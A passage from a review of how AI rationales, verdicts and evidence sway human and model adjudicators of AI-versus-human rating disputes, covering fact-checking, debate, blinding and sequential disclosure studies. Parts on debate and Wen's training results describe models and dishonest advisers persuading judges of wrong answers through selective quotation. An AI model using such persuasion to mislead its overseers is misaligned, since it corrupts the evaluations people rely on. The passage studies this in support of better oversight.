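| Both | 3.36 | 2.39 | 0.97 |

In an unbalanced dispute, the AI argues for the wrong answer and against the right one. The closest figures in the table are 2.81 for the wrong answer and 2.72 for the right one, so the right answer's lead has gone. No one in the experiment saw that combination, and on 50 general-knowledge questions the right answer would have kept a small lead, 3.28 to 2.86. The ratings without arguments also came from other people in an earlier study. Still, every kind of argument narrowed the gap in both sets of questions. (Oddly, even arguments for a correct answer lowered its rating. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for the obvious makes people wonder whether it is obvious.)

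Giving both sides an argument doesn't fully solve the problem. In the table, the gap is about as narrow with both arguments as with one. Si and colleagues had another group read GPT-3.5's cases for and against each claim, side by side. Compared with showing a single explanation, this raised accuracy from 35% to 56% on claims the single explanation got wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% on claims it got right. Both cases came from the same model, however, and a human rater with real reasons might write a better one.

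A human opinion without written reasons can also win, as it usually did with the screening panels in Stockholm. The human usually won in London too, where only the human reader gave a written opinion. We can't tell from either study how much the reasons mattered, because the AI was usually wrong in these disputes. None of the experiments here set an AI's written argument against a human rater's label and varied whether the human's reasons were included, which is the comparison most needed for adjudication.

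### What makes a rationale worth reading

A rationale helps an adjudicator find the right answer only if correct answers come with better-looking reasons than wrong ones. This can be written as a ratio:

P(reader is convinced | answer right) / P(reader is convinced | answer wrong)

A ratio of 1 means the rationale carries no information about the answer, however well it reads. Switching is a rough measure of being convinced, since the answer itself also causes some switching. For Spillner and colleagues' novices, the ratio is 76.7/73.3, or 1.05. Suppose the AI is right in 59% of disputes, as in the earlier example of a thousand items. An adjudicator who judged like these novices and found the rationale convincing should raise her estimate that the AI is right from 59% to 60%. If she judged like the experienced readers, whose ratio is 1.38, she should raise it to 67%.

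On some tasks the ratio is higher. Cohen and colleagues also gave 80 students ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, chosen so that ChatGPT-5 answered six correctly and four incorrectly. Students who saw only the model's answers got 48.5% of questions right, below the 60% the AI would have scored alone, while those who also saw its explanations got 72.5%. The explanations made students more likely to agree with the AI when it was right (89.2% against 62.5%) and more likely to find the correct answer when it was wrong (47.5% against 27.5%).

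This is strong evidence that fluent reasons don't always mislead. One likely reason is that an LSAT question contains everything needed to check the argument, so a student can compare each sentence of the AI's explanation with the text. With the puzzles, students had to translate the words back into shapes. Cohen and colleagues suggest something similar, but the two tasks also differed in the models used and the quality of their explanations. Even on the LSAT, students left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

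Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, found a similar benefit among experts. They ran trivia matches in which 23 experienced players worked in teams with AI systems. On the bonus questions, a team gave its own answer, saw answers from two AIs with confidence scores and explanations, and then chose a final answer. Teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when the explanation cited specific clues from the question. In one case, one AI backed the team's answer with 95% confidence, but the team correctly switched to the other AI's answer because its explanation quoted the question more convincingly.

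Gor and colleagues did not assign explanations at random, so the AIs may have cited clues more often on questions they understood. They found that the best single predictors of a correct answer were whether the explanation showed an understanding of the question (76% accurate) and whether its reasoning was coherent (72%). Players' choices were associated with quotations and similarity to the question's wording. Only the use of evidence ranked high for both correctness and players' choices.

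Those predictors are less impressive than they sound, because the AIs were right about 59% of the time and predicting "right" every time would therefore be about 59% accurate. A language model also scored the explanations for understanding and coherence, and may have scored some highly because it recognised the correct answer. The mismatch is still a useful warning, since a model can add quotations to a wrong answer as easily as to a right one.

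Sources can also help. In the experiments in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), they made people rely less on wrong answers and more on right ones, though broken or irrelevant links presumably would not help.

The ratio also depends on how developers train the AI. Wen and colleagues report that a version trained directly on correctness misled people far less often when it was wrong. This fits the idea that a model rewarded for convincing people will produce equally good reasons for any answer, while one rewarded for being right has less incentive to do so.

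### When the adjudicator is a model

Organisations can also have a language model settle disputes. The evidence so far suggests that rationales sway many models in much the same way as they sway people, even though models don't tire of checking long arguments as people do.

A label alone can change a model's verdict. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), five small open models judged items with false labels and were then shown the true ones. Under ordinary prompting they changed their verdicts 75% to 85% of the time, although a different way of running them cut this to between 5% and 22%. When Palta and colleagues repeated their experiment with 17 models, an argument for an answer also raised its rating, whether the answer was right or wrong. Wrong answers gained 0.8 to 1.0 points on average, compared with 0.3 to 0.4 for right answers, partly because right answers started nearer the top of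 the scale.

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen newer models as judges of answers to questions about images. The models judged whether each answer was correct, with and without an explanation, while the image, question and answer stayed the same. Adding a plain explanation reduced the share of wrong answers they rejected from 42.4% to 29.7%, and the share of right answers they rejected from 23.3% to 12.6%. The judges became more accepting but not measurably better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

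The content of the explanation mattered. Empty text that looked like an explanation made the judges slightly stricter, so they were not just responding to the presence of reasons, which people in the 1978 work seem to have done. More persuasive rhetoric did not increase the effect. Two of the 14 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, did not become more accepting of wrong answers on the main question set, but Luna did on a separate set.

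The judges' overall accuracy fell slightly, from 58.3% to about 56.5%, because the extra right answers they accepted nearly made up for the extra wrong ones. An organisation that tests a model adjudicator only on overall accuracy could easily miss the change.

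## Which parts of the AI's output can an adjudicator see without being misled?

An adjudicator can be shown only part of the AI's output. In a fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind, the safest part to show was the evidence, meaning search results and quotations without the AI's reasoning or verdict. The evidence made raters more accurate only until they had more practice, so its safety is a stronger reason to show it than its usefulness.

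### Nine ways to show one fact-check

Jain and colleagues took 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini, Google's chatbot, had given to real users. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence, and the majority label counted as correct. The AI rater, a Gemini model trained on human-written fact-checks, was right on 87.7% of the sentences, while crowdworkers who did their own research online were right on 75.1%.

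The AI was much less accurate when its confidence was low. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, it was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of the crowdworkers was right 71.3% of the time. Jain and colleagues therefore used the crowdworkers' votes on these 280 sentences and kept the AI's verdicts on the other 1,638, which raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3%.

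They then tested whether the AI could help people even on the sentences where people did better than the AI. Ten groups of crowdworkers, about 72 in each, rated low-confidence sentences. One group worked unaided. Eight saw different combinations of the search results, the evidence (quotations the AI had picked out, with links), the AI's reasoning about each claim, its verdict and its confidence. The last group saw two full outputs supporting opposite verdicts. The table shows the share of correct ratings on the 280 sentences for six of the ten groups.

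| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| The same, plus confidence | no clear change | 84% | significantly below unaided |
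| Two opposing outputs | 64.9% | no clear change | no clear change |

(The 45% follows from the other two figures in its row.)

Showing raters the AI's reasoning and verdict together raised their accuracy by about 15 points where the AI was right and lowered it by about 16 where it was wrong, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. This happened even though they had seen warnings in several places on the screen that the AI's output could mislead. Jain and colleagues then offered other raters an extra hour's pay for 80% accuracy. With that incentive, unaided raters did better on the sentences the AI got wrong (67.1%), but raters who saw the reasoning and verdict still scored far below them.

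It is harder to say which part of the output reduced accuracy. On the sentences the AI got wrong, a verdict with a confidence score caused a statistically significant drop in accuracy, but a verdict alone did not, nor did evidence and reasoning without a verdict. However, one of the displays without a significant effect had an estimated effect of −0.343 on the statistical model's scale, close to the −0.356 for the verdict with confidence. With so few raters in each group, it would be unwise to treat a bare verdict as safe.

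### What each display would do to the AI's score

These figures also show how much each display would distort a validation of the AI. If an organisation had used a group's ratings as the reference labels for the 280 sentences, the AI's score would have been the share of those ratings that agreed with it, whether both were right or both were wrong. The AI's true accuracy was 60.5%, but it would have scored 58% against unaided raters, 62% against raters who saw the evidence, and 74% against raters who saw the reasoning and verdict.

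Which display produces the most accurate labels depends on how often the AI is right. If the rates in the table held for other sentences, raters who saw the AI's full reasoning and verdict would be more accurate than raters who saw only the evidence if the AI was right more than 74% of the time. Above 76%, the AI's verdict alone would be more accurate than the raters who read it. The full display would therefore be the best choice only between 74% and 76%, and by less than half a percentage point. This calculation is rough, since people would presumably do better on easier sentences. Still, it suggests that when an AI is accurate enough for its rationale to help raters, using its verdict directly is usually more accurate than having raters review it.

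### How well the result carries over to adjudicators

Jain and colleagues compared nine displays with one unaided group. Only the evidence display raised overall accuracy significantly (p = 0.023), but with nine comparisons, one such result could be due to chance. The evidence display also did not differ significantly from most of the displays with reasoning. The results split by right and wrong verdicts are more reliable, because the harm from showing reasoning with a verdict was large (p < 0.001) and appeared both with and without a confidence score.

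A further round with 264 raters produced the paper's best result. Individual raters who saw the evidence were right on 75.1% of the 280 sentences, and their majority votes were right on 84.5%. Combining these votes with the AI's confident verdicts gave 91.3% accuracy on the whole set, compared with 89.3% for routing with unaided votes and 87.7% for the AI alone. However, the unaided votes came from the first round, and many of the later raters may have taken part before, so some of the gain may come from practice.

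A third round supports that suspicion. By then, unaided raters had improved from 67.3% to 74.1% on the 280 sentences. Routing with their majority votes reached 90.3%, and routing with evidence-assisted votes reached 90.5%. Evidence thus added almost nothing, while the complete display, with reasoning, verdict and confidence, cut individual accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%. (Without the confidence score the drop was smaller and could be chance.)

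The third round is probably the better guide for adjudication, because an adjudicator is supposed to know more than the raters she judges between. She may gain little from seeing the AI's quotations, and she has more to lose from seeing its conclusions. She may also work more slowly, since every display slowed the raters compared with working unaided.

The 280 sentences resemble an adjudicator's caseload in how often the AI was right, which was 60.5% of the time, compared with 59% of disputes in the earlier example of a thousand items. But these raters didn't see a human rater's objection, and people don't always disagree with the AI on the sentences where it is unsure. Jain and colleagues also chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, which slightly favours routing.

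Their definition of over-reliance causes a more basic problem. They sorted the sentences by whether the AI's final verdict was right, without checking whether the evidence was good. An AI can find sound quotations and then draw the wrong conclusion from them, as it would have done with the strawberries if the true label were "inaccurate". If many of the AI's errors were like this, the evidence display looked harmless because the evidence was right. A search that turned up only the 58.8 mg figure might have misled the nutritionist as much as the rationale did. Testing this would require sorting the sentences by whether the quotations pointed to the wrong answer.

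### Evidence beside an explanation

An adjudicator might be able to read the AI's reasons without being misled if the evidence were easy to reach. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) showed 208 crowdworkers eight claims from fact-checking websites. Each claim came with a small open model's verdict, the model's certainty and two source documents that opened with a click. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of why the model was more or less certain, and a third saw only a restatement of the verdict and certainty. For each claim, participants chose either to use the AI's verdict or to "do more research".

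Participants accepted the AI's verdict 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% when it was wrong. Explanations made no clear difference. Participants accepted wrong verdicts 39.5% of the time with an explanation of the verdict, 32.1% with an explanation of the uncertainty and 35.5% with neither. These results are much better than those from the full display at DeepMind, and the source documents are a plausible reason. Participants reported using the documents in 67.8% of decisions, more than anything else on the screen, and some said they spotted errors by comparing an explanation with its source.

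But every group could open the documents, so the experiment can't show that the documents prevented the harm. Participants also had an easier choice than an adjudicator does, because a doubtful participant could choose "do more research" and avoid the AI's error without finding the right answer. The experiment used only eight claims, four of them with wrong verdicts. The researchers had also edited the explanations so that each one discussed particular passages, which may have made them unusually easy to check.

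Worryingly, the explanations discouraged participants from opening all the documents, which they did 83% of the time without explanations but only 55% and 57% of the time in the groups that had them. An explanation partly replaced the material that would have exposed its mistakes. How easily people can reach a source matters too. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues report that in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, where the evidence was behind links to other websites, participants clicked on a source only 22% to 28% of the time.

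In early trials, the researchers asked people to decide whether each claim was true or false. They changed the question after three sessions because people tended to read the documents and ignore the AI. This behavior was a problem for a study of AI advice, but it is roughly what one would want from an adjudicator.

In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) compared written reasons with highlighting. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 crowdworkers whether a tutor's praise of a student was effective. GPT-4 gave a label, which was right 80% of the time, and sometimes added a written reason, highlights on the relevant words, or both. The table shows how often participants were wrong when GPT-4 was wrong.

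| What participants saw | Tutors | Crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 51.6% | 53.6% |
| Label | 66.0% | 75.5% |
| Label and highlights | 65.4% | 79.2% |
| Label and written reason | 75.0% | 79.7% |
| Label, highlights and reason | 71.8% | 83.9% |

The label caused most of the harm. Written reasons added significantly to it, but highlights did not. This fits the DeepMind result, since highlights point to material and leave the reader to interpret it. But the highlights always came with a label, so Chen and colleagues' study doesn't show how they would work alone. Each participant also saw only four wrong labels per display. Neither kind of explanation improved overall accuracy, and participants spent ten to thirteen seconds on each item with an explanation, compared with six or seven with a bare label.

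### Accurate quotations that mislead

The case for showing evidence depends on who chose it. One of the claims in *Show me the evidence* was that a windmill could spin until it falls apart without generating the energy it took to build. The claim came from a real passage, which says this may be true of a badly placed windmill, but that one at a good site could generate that energy in three years or less. Someone had kept the first half and dropped the second. A tool that checks quotations word for word, as DeepMind's did, would accept the first half even though it is misleading on its own.

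Readers can also judge evidence by the wrong signs. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues removed source names so that familiarity wouldn't sway participants. The participants then tried to guess which documents were reliable, and some gave more credit to those with statistics. A model trained to win raters' approval could learn to exploit this habit.

Research on debate provides direct evidence about this kind of selection. In a debate, two AI systems or people argue for opposing answers, and a judge who knows less than they do decides who is right. Researchers hope that lying will be harder than exposing a lie. They compare debate with a control called consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. The judge can question the adviser but hears no opponent. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding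 whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in consultancy. So is an adjudicator who reads the AI's rationale beside a human rater's label, which comes with no rationale.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), debaters and advisers, mostly from New York University's debate team, argued about short science-fiction stories that the judges couldn't read. They could show the judges verified quotations. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies, in which they heard from a single adviser. Advisers quoted more of the story per round than debaters did, but the extra evidence didn't protect judges from dishonest advisers, who fooled them 40% of the time. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the adviser to show the key passage.

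The DeepMind model was not trying to deceive, so this test is harsher than most adjudicators face. But the model Wen and colleagues trained also quoted selectively in support of wrong answers.

### Does a second advocate help?

When Michael and colleagues replaced the human debaters with GPT-4, debate lost its advantage over consultancy, and judges scored 78% with debate and 80% with consultancy. GPT-4 argued badly for wrong answers, so judges didn't need an opposing debater to see that those answers were wrong.

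*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) got a different result with stronger models on the same kind of stories. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another model picked the most persuasive. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with only the question and the two answers. Judges who could question the debaters did no better than those who read a fixed transcript, so an adjudicator need only spend the time it takes to read the debate.

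Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the models were, this time with language models as judges. More persuasive advisers made the judges less accurate, while more persuasive debaters made them more accurate. If people respond the same way, one-sided rationales will become more dangerous as models improve, and debates more useful.

Another test by Khan and colleagues supports showing adjudicators only the evidence. The judges, again language models, saw quotations, arguments or both. They did best with quotations alone and worst with arguments alone, in both debate and consultancy. Quotations favoured the side with the right answer, and arguments let the other side explain them away. The researchers still showed human judges both, because people would find quotations alone harder to read.

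Work since 2025 has moved from stories to real claims, about which judges already have opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19 before and after hearing from GPT-4o, which could cite reference sources. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy barely changed it (61.4% before, 60.0% after).

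Although the overall result for consultancy was flat, judges often changed their answers. When a right adviser contradicted a judge who was wrong, the judge ended up with the right answer in 74.7% of sessions, but when a wrong adviser contradicted a judge who was right, the judge gave up the right answer in 50.7% of sessions. At that rate, an adjudicator who reached the right verdict alone would abandon it about half the time after reading a one-sided case against it.

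Debate helped mostly by keeping judges who were already right from changing their minds. Among judges with mainstream views on COVID-19, judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies. Judges with sceptical views gained less from the second advocate (69.0% in debates against 64.3% in consultancies, a difference that could be chance).

People who are unsure of their own answers seem to have no protection against a single advocate. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports conversations with language models in which true and false positions were equally persuasive to such people. False positions were less persuasive only to people who were already confident of the truth. Adjudicators are often unsure, and strong confidence isn't a reliable defence either, because 45% of the answers people gave with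 at least 90% confidence were wrong.

The largest recent study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), suggests a more modest benefit from debate. In it, 507 people judged statements about little-known scientific and technical topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, with arguments written by Claude Opus 4.5. Judges who read a debate improved from 41.3% to 57.6%, while those who heard from a single adviser went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

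The debate group's improvement was statistically significant, but the group started well below chance, so it had more room to improve. The final scores are a fairer comparison, and with apparently fewer than 100 judges in each group, the nine-point gap between them could be luck. Even after a debate, judges were right only slightly more often than chance. Accuracy was higher, at 65.3%, when Carro and colleagues combined several judges' answers after a debate, weighted by confidence. Discussion among the judges added nothing to the gain from reading the debate.

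Organisations that use a model as the adjudicator can't count on the same benefit. In the same study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.8% to 90.4% but seemed to lower Claude Sonnet 4's, from 85.3% to 78.9%.

### Why opposing arguments did nothing at DeepMind

The DeepMind raters who saw opposing outputs did about as well as unaided raters, whether the AI's usual verdict was right or wrong. Adding the second output removed the harm caused by a single rationale, but also all of its benefit. Raters were significantly less accurate with the two outputs than with the evidence alone (64.9% against 73.3%).

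Jain and colleagues suggest that the raters may have given up on the text because it was twice as long as in the next longest display. They also note that they had not trained their model to argue for both sides. In addition, the two outputs didn't respond to each other, whereas debaters in the other experiments had several rounds to attack each other's claims, which is how a debate is supposed to expose a lie.

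The judges' access to information probably matters as much. In the experiments by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues, judges could learn about the story only through the debaters. The DeepMind raters could search the web. Carro and colleagues cite earlier work in which debate had no consistent advantage when judges and debaters had the same information. In other work they cite, debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong. On these 280 sentences, the AI did worse than the people it was meant to help.

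This suggests that different adjudicators need different displays. The nutritionist can look up the vitamin C content of strawberries, so she probably needs little more than the quotations. If she had to rule on a document too long for her to read, she would depend on others to find the relevant passages, and a second advocate would be useful. A critic might be enough instead. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the judge sees the problem, one proposed answer and a critic's argument, and no one has to argue fully for a rival answer.

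Most disputes already involve a human rater as well as the AI. An organisation could ask both raters for the passages they relied on and give the adjudicator a single list, without saying who supplied what. The rater who marked the strawberry sentence "inaccurate" would have submitted the range, and the AI would have submitted the 58.8 mg figure. This would keep the evidence display's main strength, that it contains no conclusion, and reduce its main weakness, that one rater selects all the evidence. The AI could still have an advantage if it supplied nine quotations and the human supplied one, so both should have the same limit on quotations.

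## Does hiding or delaying the AI's answer protect the decision?

Merging both raters' quotations into one list hides which rater is the AI. An organisation can also hide the AI's verdict, its confidence, its reasons, and the fact that anyone disagreed about the item. It can hide each of these permanently or only until the adjudicator has recorded her own decision.

Hiding the AI's answer protects an adjudicator's decision as long as nothing else reveals that answer. Delaying it protects her first decision in the same way, but results differ on how often people change that decision once they see the AI's answer. In one experiment, experts hardly ever did, while in another they gave up a correct first answer in a third of cases.

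### What to hide, and how it leaks

| What to hide | How to hide it | How it can leak |
|---|---|---|
| Which rater is the AI | Unlabelled answers in random order, with rationales in a common format | Length, style, marks drawn on an image |
| The AI's verdict | Show the item without either rater's answer | The human's answer, if she knows that the two differ |
| The AI's confidence | Delete the score | A ranked list, or words such as "clearly" |
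| The AI's reasons | Show no reasons, or only quotations | Quotations that all point one way |
| That the item is disputed | Mix in undisputed items | A queue that consists almost entirely of disputes |

Hiding the source stops an adjudicator from trusting or distrusting an answer because a machine gave it, but the answer can still influence her. The students in Berzak and colleagues' study left many of the parsers' errors uncorrected, even though they didn't know a program had made them. Hiding the source can even do harm if it removes useful suspicion. Sossavi and colleagues' second readers corrected more errors when they knew who had read first.

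The source is also hard to hide. If the AI writes three paragraphs and the human rater writes "range too wide?", randomizing their order won't hide which is the AI's. In the London screening study, the format alone was enough to identify the AI. One remedy is to give both raters a form with the same fields and word limits. Another is to have an editor or a language model rewrite both rationales in one style, though this could make a weak reason seem strong or lose the detail that mattered. Both remedies are based on common sense, not experimental findings.

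When there are only two possible labels, an adjudicator who sees the human's label and knows that the raters disagreed can work out the AI's label, so hiding it achieves nothing. Hiding it works only if she sees neither label or doesn't know that the item is disputed. To keep her from knowing, the disputed items must be mixed with many undisputed ones. In the earlier example, the raters disagreed on 290 of a thousand items. If the adjudicator received all thousand with the human's labels attached, she would know only that the AI disagreed with 29% of them. If she received the 290 disputed items and 30 others, she could assume that the AI always disagreed and be right 91% of the time.

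Even if an adjudicator sees no labels, she can infer that an item is probably hard if she knows it is disputed. She may spend longer on it or be more willing to call it undecidable. The extra care might improve her decision, but if she also reviews a sample of items the raters agreed on, she should give them the same care, or the comparison between the two groups will be unfair.

### Hiding a score but leaving the ranking

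Forensic science has the longest experience with experts who check a machine's suggestions. Police use an automated fingerprint identification system (AFIS) to compare a fingerprint from a crime scene with millions of stored prints. The system returns a ranked, scored list of similar prints, and a human examiner decides whether any of them matches. This shows how an expert can learn a machine's confidence in more than one way, although it is not adjudication, because no human rater has objected to the machine's answer.

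In *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, a technical report that preceded a 2012 journal article, Dror and Wertheim (2011) inserted altered candidate lists into the ordinary casework of 23 examiners who didn't know about the test. In the experiment on ranking, each examiner compared 160 crime-scene marks with lists of 10 or 20 candidates, for a total of 55,200 comparisons across all examiners. Most lists contained no match. In the others, the researchers placed the true match at or near the top or bottom, varying each match's position between examiners.

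The examiners failed to identify 502 of the 1,832 true matches. They missed 26.2% of those at the top of the list, 26.3% of those at the bottom, and slightly more in between, but these differences could be due to chance. However, examiners spent longer on a match when it was at the top, and in quick comparisons they were more likely to miss a match lower on the list. The result for quick comparisons is weaker evidence because the examiners chose how long to spend on each print.

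False identifications also came more often from the top of the list, sometimes when the true match was further down, but there were only 49, or 12 excluding clerical errors. In a separate experiment, Dror and Wertheim changed the scores and found no effect on how examiners judged the matching prints. Deleting the scores alone would therefore probably have achieved little, because examiners could still see from the order of the list which print the machine ranked highest.

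*Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) tested 149 laypeople on a similar task with faces. Participants compared a photograph of a robber with photographs of three other men, none of whom was the robber. Each man was shown with a made-up confidence score of 98, 90 or 84. Participants rated the men's similarity to the robber from 1 to 7, and the averages were 4.21 for the man with the score of 98, 3.58 for 90 and 3.20 for 84. But they picked each man as the robber about equally often. The faces always appeared from highest score to lowest, so the order may explain the ratings as well as the scores do.

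In a second task, invented biographies replaced the scores. Of the participants who picked someone, 51.2% picked the man with a record of similar crimes, and about a quarter picked each of the others. The biographies thus changed decisions, although the scores had not, which might mean that it is more important to hide an AI's written reasons than its confidence. The evidence is weak, because the two tasks used different faces and most participants failed the attention check.

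Stewart and Kukucka suggest hiding the scores and shuffling the candidate list. The police fingerprint service described in *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* was considering the same change in 2023, but the paper says the change needs further research. An AI rater that gives one verdict per item produces no candidate list. However, if the organisation sorts the adjudicator's queue by the AI's confidence, the order can still reveal that confidence, so the queue needs shuffling too.

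### Two blind evaluations from 2026

The adjudication in *JEV-as-a-Judge* shows how thoroughly researchers can blind adjudicators when they plan it in advance. It covered 183 items on which the AI judges JEV and GPT-6 had given verdicts. Exactly one judge matched the benchmark's label on 108 items, neither did on 55, and both did on the remaining 20, which served as controls. The researchers swapped the order of the responses and gave each item a meaningless code that only their analysis scripts could link to the judges' verdicts. The judges had given labels and probabilities without written reasons, so adjudicators could not identify them by writing style.

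The human annotator could use reference works, calculators and code, but not language-model assistants. An adjudicator who asks a chatbot about a disputed item brings back the kind of influence the blinding was meant to remove.

Because there were only 20 controls, an annotator who assumed every item was disputed would have been right 89% of the time. This mattered little, because she saw no labels and couldn't work out which one either judge had given. The controls were more useful as a check on the human decisions, which matched the benchmark's label on 18 of the 20 and were indecisive on the other two.

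Anthropic's language model Claude Fable 5.1 replaced the planned second annotator, and the researchers recorded the change as a deviation from the protocol. The model judged all 183 items again under the same blinding. If it agreed with the first annotator, that annotator's decision stood. One of the paper's authors, who had seen the overall results but didn't know which response either judge had favoured, decided the other 39 items.

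A person therefore made every final decision, but a language model determined which decisions were reviewed. If Claude and GPT-6 tend to make the same mistakes, Claude would agree with the annotator's errors in GPT-6's favour, so nobody would review them, but it would send many of the errors against GPT-6 to the author. The corrections would then mostly raise GPT-6's score, which is how checking only disagreements inflates scores.

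The published counts allow a rough check of how much this could matter. On JudgeBench, GPT-6 beat JEV by 57 disputes to one, and the author decided 15 of the 91 items. At least 42 of GPT-6's wins therefore came from the annotator alone, so GPT-6 would still lead even if all 15 of the author's decisions had favored JEV. On RewardBench, GPT-6 won by 17 to 5 and the author decided 21 of the 50 items, so that result depends much more on the author's decisions.

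*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) used blind labels to compare four automatic ways of scoring AI agents. The agents handled simulated customer requests for an airline and a shop in 2,160 conversations. Two annotators labelled 120 of these, judging whether the agent had handled the request correctly, followed company policy, and changed the customer's data only when it should.

Each annotator received the policy, the customer's situation, the full transcript and a record of the changes the agent had made. Im withheld all four evaluators' verdicts, the benchmark's own answer and the name of the agent's model. The sample included conversations on which the evaluators agreed, so the annotators couldn't assume there was a dispute.

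The annotators found 11 conversations in which the agent had made a change it should have refused, such as cancelling a booking against the rules. The study's main language-model judge, GPT-4.1 mini, had passed all 11. Annotators who had seen its verdicts might have wrongly passed these conversations too.

The blinding was less complete for the simplest of the four evaluators, a rule that compares whether the task called for a change with whether one occurred. The annotators could see whether a change had occurred and had to judge for themselves whether the task called for one, so they were partly repeating the rule's method. Im also counted a conversation among the 11 only if the annotators rejected the agent's decision and an unexpected change had occurred. The rule caught all 11, but if "unexpected" means the same there as in the rule, it could not have missed any of them.

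The rule does worse on a broader count. The annotators rejected the agent's decision about changing data in 53 conversations. The rule marked 24 of these as failures, while the strongest language-model judge marked 34, though the judge also failed more conversations that were correct. Hiding a rater's verdicts is not enough to protect the decision if the definition of a right answer is partly based on that rater's method.

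Im, who designed the study, and a colleague labeled the 120 conversations. They disagreed about at least one label in 62 of them and settled the disagreements in a meeting. One person's expectations can decide the outcome of such a meeting. But Im published both sets of original labels and a written reason for each settled label, so other researchers can recalculate the results from the original labels.

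### Deciding before seeing the AI

An adjudicator who stays blind never learns what the AI found. Sequential disclosure avoids this by letting her record a decision, look at the AI's output and then revise.

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested delaying the AI's answer with 19 veterinary radiologists. Each looked for 33 possible findings in 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's predictions together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded provisional decisions first, then saw the predictions and could change their decisions.

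The AI put a red triangle beside any finding it scored at 60% confidence or higher. Findings just above and just below that threshold had almost the same confidence scores, so a sudden jump in how often radiologists reported them suggests that the triangle influenced the radiologists. Those who saw the AI's output immediately reported 20% of the findings just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it, a jump of 28 percentage points. Among those who decided on their own first, the rates were 25% and 40%, a jump of 15 points.

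Something other than the triangle probably caused most of that 15-point jump, because the eight radiologists who decided first changed only 70 of their 10,560 provisional decisions after seeing it. The difference between the two jumps, about 13 points, is therefore a fair estimate of the triangle's influence, and deciding first seems to have removed nearly all of it.

The effect on accuracy is much less certain. The table covers the findings on which radiologists rarely disagree, where the reference labels are most reliable. Standard errors are in brackets.

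| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the AI at once | 96% (1) | 62% (2) |
| Decided first | 94% (1) | 66% (4) |

The pattern is consistent with the idea that deciding first protects people from the AI's wrong answers and makes them miss some of its right ones. But the four-point gap has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so it could easily be chance.

These were also the findings on which the order mattered least. On findings that radiologists often dispute, those who saw the AI's answer immediately reported 73% of the findings it flagged, and those who decided first reported 64%. On the rest, the gap was close to zero. Disputed items in an adjudication are more like these often-disputed findings, so deciding first may protect an adjudicator more than the table suggests. Fogliato and colleagues couldn't measure this well, because the reference labels are least reliable on the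 often-disputed findings.

Deciding first didn't make the radiologists noticeably slower (both groups averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray), but it left them reluctant to change their answers. They made 70 changes, and the 65 that matched the AI's answer covered only about 5% of the cases where they had disagreed with it. By the overall accuracy figures, the AI was right in roughly two-thirds of the remaining disagreements. The radiologists seem to have anchored on their own first answers instead of the AI's. Fogliato and colleagues mention several known reasons for this, including people's tendency to look for support for what they already think.

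Earlier experiments with laypeople gave mixed results. Fogliato and colleagues report that Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found less reliance on wrong AI advice when people had to decide before seeing it. Green and Chen found that the same requirement improved predictions only marginally, and Fogliato and others found no difference in an earlier experiment.

People don't always keep their first decision, either. In Pesapane and colleagues' study, radiologists gave up a correct first reading of a mammogram in about a third of cases, possibly because the AI's wrong grade was only one step from theirs and switching felt like a small correction. The veterinary radiologists had to reverse a yes or a no to agree with the AI. An adjudicator who chooses between "accurate" and "inaccurate" is in the same position as the veterinary radiologists, but one who gives a score from 1 to 5 is closer to the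 mammogram readers.

### Holding the AI back in a screening service

de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, describe a Scottish service that delayed the AI's opinion for real patients. Their study, called GEMINI, covered 10,889 women screened in Aberdeen in 2023. Two people read each mammogram, and a third decided if they disagreed. None of the three could see the AI's opinion. If they decided not to recall a woman whom the AI had flagged, two or three senior readers looked again, this time with the AI's suspicious regions outlined in yellow.

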